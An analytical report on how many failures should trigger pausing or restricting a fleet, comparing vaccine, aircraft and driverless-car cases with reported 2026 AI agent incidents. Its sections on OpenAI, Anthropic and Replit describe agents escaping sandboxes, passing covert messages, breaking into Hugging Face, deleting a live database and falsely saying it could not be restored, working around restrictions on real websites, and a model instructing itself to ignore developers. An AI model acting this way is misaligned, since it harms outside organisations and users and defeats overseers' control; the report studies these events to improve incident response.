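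The problem then came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 10 November, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing the traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite earlier corrective steps (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every market, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet.

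By November the DMV was judging Waymo's fixes as well as its cars. A dozen harmless events might have justified a software update if they had been the first, but they came after two restrictions and a software fix, so they were evidence that the company didn't yet understand the cause.

A full suspension might also have led to more serious crashes than barring the cars only from freeways, because passengers could have switched to human drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the switched journeys would have had 20 times as many serious crashes. The claim is the company's own and doesn't show how its cars compare in construction zones, where a restriction could still make everyone safer.

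### What moved each decision

| Case | Severity | Mechanism known at the time | Repeated pattern | Substitute | Expected ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | Surgery for over half of the reported infants | No | Most cases within a week of a dose | Medical treatment, but no other vaccine | Easy before the rotavirus season |
| Johnson & Johnson | Dangerous clots that needed unusual treatment | Partly | Six similar cases | Two other vaccines | Easy, apart from public trust |
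| 737 MAX | Everyone on board killed | Yes | Two similar flights | Other aircraft | Easy once Boeing had a fix |
| Cruise | A pedestrian dragged | Yes | None for this fault | Human drivers | Easy once the update was ready |
| Waymo, floods | Possible loss of control | Yes | None needed | Other routes | Very easy |
| Waymo, freeways | No injuries | Partly | Three rounds of incidents | Ordinary streets | Easy to lift, hard to justify lifting |

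Decision-makers tended to require fewer events when the harm was more severe, but not always. An airliner fleet was grounded only after two crashes, whereas driverless car routes were changed after one incident in which water reached an empty car. Much of the difference is explained by the consequences of acting, since grounding hundreds of aircraft costs billions of dollars and changing a map only slows some passengers' journeys. The FAA also took a less expensive step by issuing a directive to pilots, but this relied on them to catch the fault within seconds. An operator that responds to an agent's failure by asking users to check its actions makes a similar assumption, and should measure how often they succeed.

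Knowing the mechanism mattered most when it showed that a specific change would help. Nobody could repair the vaccines, so regulators could only issue warnings, restrict use or withdraw them. The car companies could disable one behaviour and keep the rest of the service running, and an agent's operator can usually do the same.

Decision-makers also tended to underestimate how long a halt would last. CDC planned to postpone RotaShield for about four months, but the vaccine never returned. The FAA's temporary grounding lasted 20 months, and Cruise's pause continued after the software fault that prompted it was fixed. Only the Johnson & Johnson pause and Waymo's spring restrictions ended within weeks. When an operator estimates *C* for a temporary suspension, it should multiply the daily cost by the time needed to satisfy everyone who can object to a restart, which may take much longer than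 writing a fix.

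## What have AI developers and governments done after agents failed?

AI developers have sometimes changed a whole fleet after one failure, as Waymo did after a failure involving flooded roads, but at other times they have continued despite several warnings.

| Case | What the developer had seen | Time to act | What it changed | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Widespread complaints | 3 days | Returned all ChatGPT users to an earlier version | Stricter launch rules |
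| Replit, July 2025 | 1 deleted database | About 2 days | Began separating test data from live data in customers' apps | A planned mode without actions |
| Codex, July 2026 | "A handful" of deletions | Up to 6 weeks | Added a check on the target of each deletion | Not known |
| OpenAI research, July 2026 | 3 warnings, then an attack on another company | About 8 weeks from the first warning | Paused some research runs and some training | Another escape in September |
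| OpenAI research, September 2026 | 1 escape | Up to 5 days | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models | Restart without internet access |
| Anthropic research, July 2026 | 3 break-ins | The month it found them | Halted cybersecurity evaluations | Pauses in some training |
| Anthropic research, October 2026 | Mostly minor actions on real websites | Up to 3 months from one July case | Suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations | Not known |

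The first three changes affected customers and the other four affected research.

### Changes that reached customers

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. About two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that such a deletion should never be possible. Replit had started to give apps separate databases for development and live use, and it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

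One report was enough here because the agent's session showed what it had done. Replit could separate the databases without knowing the failure rate, because the change stops very little legitimate work and also protects live data from mistakes with other causes.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o is one of the best-documented rollbacks of an AI model, although GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was working as a chatbot rather than an agent. The update had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

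The flattery was common enough for users to notice within a weekend, so OpenAI did not need rare-event statistics to detect it. OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, because some testers felt before the release that the model was slightly off. But the standard tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. The trial showed that users liked the answers, but people often like flattery, and a staged release catches only the failures that somebody measures. OpenAI later said that it would block a launch over such concerns even if testers' impressions were the only evidence.

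The Codex fix was much narrower but took longer. Shumer reported his deleted files on 10 July 2026, and OpenAI had added its check on deletions by 20 August. A company can often go back to an earlier version within a day because that version already exists, but it has to write and test a narrow rule. An operator can restrict permissions immediately and lift the restriction when the rule is ready.

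### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert, and CyberScoop gives the date testing resumed.

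| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet | One team noticed, but testing and training continued |
| 27 June | An alert, traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | An outage that the agents had caused | Repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July |
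| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 11 July, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Under the *C*/*L* rule, the first warning would probably have justified a halt. No customer would have lost any work. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the test for a few days would have cost $100,000 in lost research, and that an attack on another company does $10 million of damage. OpenAI should then have stopped the test if it saw more than a 1% chance that stopping would prevent an attack.

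The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, so they had seen only one of the three warnings that had reached the company as a whole. An operator that sets a threshold of two or three reports therefore also needs someone who receives all of them.

The July repair also addressed the wrong class of failure. Staff treated the outage as a security weakness in one service, removed the credentials that the agents had obtained and rebuilt the service. On the day they finished, agents regained internet access by a different route and set up a new message board. No attacker was involved, but the agents varied their technique as an attacker would, so a fix for a single route was unlikely to work for long.

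This is easier to see in hindsight. The decision of 27 June would look more reasonable if the on-call staff had dealt with hundreds of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless than if such alerts were rare. OpenAI's own wording varies. Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day says "should have".

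OpenAI had tools that could have helped, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the attack. It is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar failure.

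### What OpenAI paused and what it kept running

After the July alert, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. As of 26 August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

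OpenAI had a second reason for this response, so it doesn't show how many failures the company thinks should lead to a pause. Early tests suggested that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. According to Fortune, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra wherever its controls fell short of the new standard. The failures did add urgency. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counts at least three escapes from test environments in the three weeks before the slowdown.

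Customers' agents kept running throughout. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customers' data or how its products worked. It also had two reasons to expect fewer such failures among customers.

First, the research agents ran with fewer safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, which corresponds to *p*, the chance of failing in the dangerous situation. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce this rate more than 100-fold.

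The other reason concerns *q*, how often that situation arises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents mostly got into trouble when they were stuck, and few customers ask for a hack that may be impossible.

Customers could still see more failures than researchers, even at a lower failure rate, if they run many more tasks. For example, if researchers ran 10,000 tasks of this kind and customers ran ten million, a rate 100 times lower among customers would produce ten times as many failures. The model that drove the attack was for internal use only, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already had, also took part. OpenAI's result is a good reason not to suspend every customer's agent after a research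 failure, but it doesn't measure how often customers' agents fail.

OpenAI monitors some customers' agents for similar behaviour. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop a single conversation, which lets an operator act on one suspicious run without changing the rest of the fleet. OpenAI warns that the system may flag legitimate work and miss real problems, and still advises developers to require a person's approval for consequential actions.

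### A second pause after one escape

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts, OpenAI paused training about two hours late.

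OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 25 September and announced that it was pausing training on its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll, who wrote that "all inference" for those models (any running of them) had also stopped.

Querying a chatbot does far less damage than breaking into a company, but it led to a similarly broad pause. As with Waymo's return to freeways, the new failure was evidence about how well the earlier fix had worked. It was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger controls 33 days earlier, on 18 August.

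The controls may still have helped. At a rate of three escapes in three weeks, OpenAI would have expected about 4.7 in 33 days, and the chance of one or none would have been about 5%. But much of the research was on hold during those weeks, so there were fewer runs in which an agent could escape. OpenAI may also not have found every case. Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce reported a possible attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

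OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It told the Associated Press that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

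Neither condition includes a number. A numerical version might require 30,000 test runs without an escape, which by the rule of three would put the escape rate below one in 10,000. Those runs would have to include agents stuck on impossible tasks, or they would show little about the situation that caused trouble in July.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, which is already used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement would put the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue. This could prevent a hasty restart, but its effectiveness depends heavily on who judges the argument.

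OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training, four weeks after it announced the pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access in this training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a test in which the company's strongest models attacked the new set-up and found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between tasks. Learning of these weaknesses from a test is much better than learning of them from another company.

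### Anthropic's widest change followed its mildest cases

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, after the records search described earlier found three break-ins at real organisations. In mid-August it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, becoming the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

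Anthropic paused training in only some environments. The company told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It also agreed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its report that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to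 find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A mild failure can justify a wide change if the change causes little disruption and the next failure might be worse. Customers lost nothing when Anthropic took its own tests offline. The two-month delay in noticing the failure was another reason to act, because a company that takes that long can't assume that the cases it knows about are the worst ones.

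Offline tests also can't show how an agent treats real websites, so the first person to see a new failure there may be a customer. Simulated websites can fill some of the gap, but a model may detect that they are fake. The UK AI Security Institute faced the same choice and changed its approach to internet access in tests after Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs that deliberately allowed internet access. Keeping some tests online with close monitoring would give more realistic results but risk harming outsiders who never agreed to take part.

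### What governments have done

In September 2026 OpenAI warned several US agencies that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on their websites, and the agencies mostly responded by checking for damage. In one case, agents found public information on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. The SEC said the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of effects on its website or databases.

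President Donald Trump rejected a broader slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports, although he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. Some lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

According to one secondary account, the US Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Unlike the developers' research pauses, a suspension of released models would have affected customers directly.

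### Does any written rule set a number?

Several companies and governments have written rules for responding to AI incidents. The main ones have different triggers, and none requires an operator to change its fleet after a set number of failures.

| Rule | What triggers it | Events needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A level of capability | None | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
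| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | An AI safety incident, as staff judge it | No number | Investigation, containment and any report the law requires |
| OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework | A case that an employee flags | 1 | Review and usually publication |
| OpenAI's rule for critical alerts in research | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | 1 | A pause, unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
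| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 1 | A report to the state within 15 days |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident" | 1 | A first report within 2 to 15 days |

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under the Californian and European rules. The framework lists possible sources of incident reports, including monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Response teams then look for the cause, scope and effect. Under the framework, staff use their own judgement to decide whether something counts as an incident and how severe it is, much as on-call staff did on 27 June.

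OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents are more specific. In September the company wrote that it was "past time" to define such standards, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

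One case is enough for publication, even if its significance is uncertain. This threshold is sensible for sharing information, because a mistaken report does little harm, but it would be a poor one for suspending a service. A published incident can also contain many failures. In one of the first six, OpenAI reported 27 summaries of a model's own work in which the model had written instructions to itself, including to ignore developers' messages.

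Anthropic's best-known commitment to pause also depended on capabilities rather than failures. It had agreed to stop development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened the wording in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Capability thresholds let a company act before anything goes wrong, but they don't help with an agent that deletes the wrong folder, since that takes no special ability.

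California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
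- A catastrophic risk, such as one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most agent failures fall far below these levels. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only under the fourth heading, and even that is open to dispute. The law's thresholds also apply to harm from a single incident. If one fault in a fleet deleted $1,000 worth of files from each of two million users, the total loss would be $2 billion. But if each deletion counted as a separate incident, none would come close to the $1 billion level. A rule for fleets would have to add up failures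 that share a cause, as the EU already requires financial firms to do.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they have two days to make a first report of disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that has signed the code must also reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are not acceptable.

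The Act's coverage of failures in research is less clear. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that the exemption covers a sealed test, and a regulator could reply that the test stopped being sealed when the agents reached another company's servers.

There are good reasons not to set a single threshold in law. Failures range from trivial to catastrophic, the right threshold depends on how burdensome the change is, and a company could stay below any limit by dividing its reports into narrower classes. OpenAI's rule for critical alerts avoids these problems by requiring staff to stop when they are unsure. The rule covers only research, where a pause doesn't interrupt customers. An operator could use a similar default for customers' agents if the automatic step were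 mild, such as requiring approval for one tool.

### The call for a recall

In October 2026 Gary Marcus called for a recall of agents connected to the internet. He had already criticised the industry in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, arguing that developers patch problems after they appear and have no guarantee that future models won't cause similar ones.

The events of 2026 support part of his case. Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the failures weren't limited to one model or company. OpenAI's first repair in July failed within days, and its August controls failed within five weeks. Some failures went unnoticed for months. The victims were often organisations that had never used the agents, so they couldn't protect themselves by choosing safer settings.

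Developers prefer narrower changes, and some evidence supports them too. Most of the known break-ins came from research models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's own measurement suggests that the safeguards around its products make a large difference. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly sets out different protections for research, internal use and customers. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If so, the remedy is to fix the test environments, because recalling customers' agents would not address the cause.

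A rough calculation shows how much hidden harm a recall would have to prevent. Suppose that Codex's five million weekly users each gain $20 a week from an agent with internet access. Recalling it would cost them $100 million a week. Wang and colleagues found 72 public cases of harm in real use, across all companies, in 22 months. If only 5% of such cases become public, about 15 happened each week, and the average case would have to cost $6.6 million to justify the recall. If only 0.1% become public, that average falls to about $130,000. Known losses, such as deleted folders, are mostly well below both amounts, so the case for a full recall depends on harm that nobody has found or on a rare disaster.

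That isn't a reason to dismiss it, because the companies with the best view of those harms have repeatedly noticed them late. The 100-fold figure also comes from OpenAI itself. If outside researchers could check a random sample of customers' runs, with suitable privacy protections, they could show whether break-ins of this kind happen outside research.

A recall also doesn't have to remove agents from use. Some of Waymo's recalls were software updates, and the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers could let agents keep reading websites but require a person's approval before they submit a form, upload a file or use a password they have found. This would have stopped the false police tip if the person approving it had read it. Users would lose some convenience, and an agent could still find ways around the rule, but most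 of the $100 million a week would remain.
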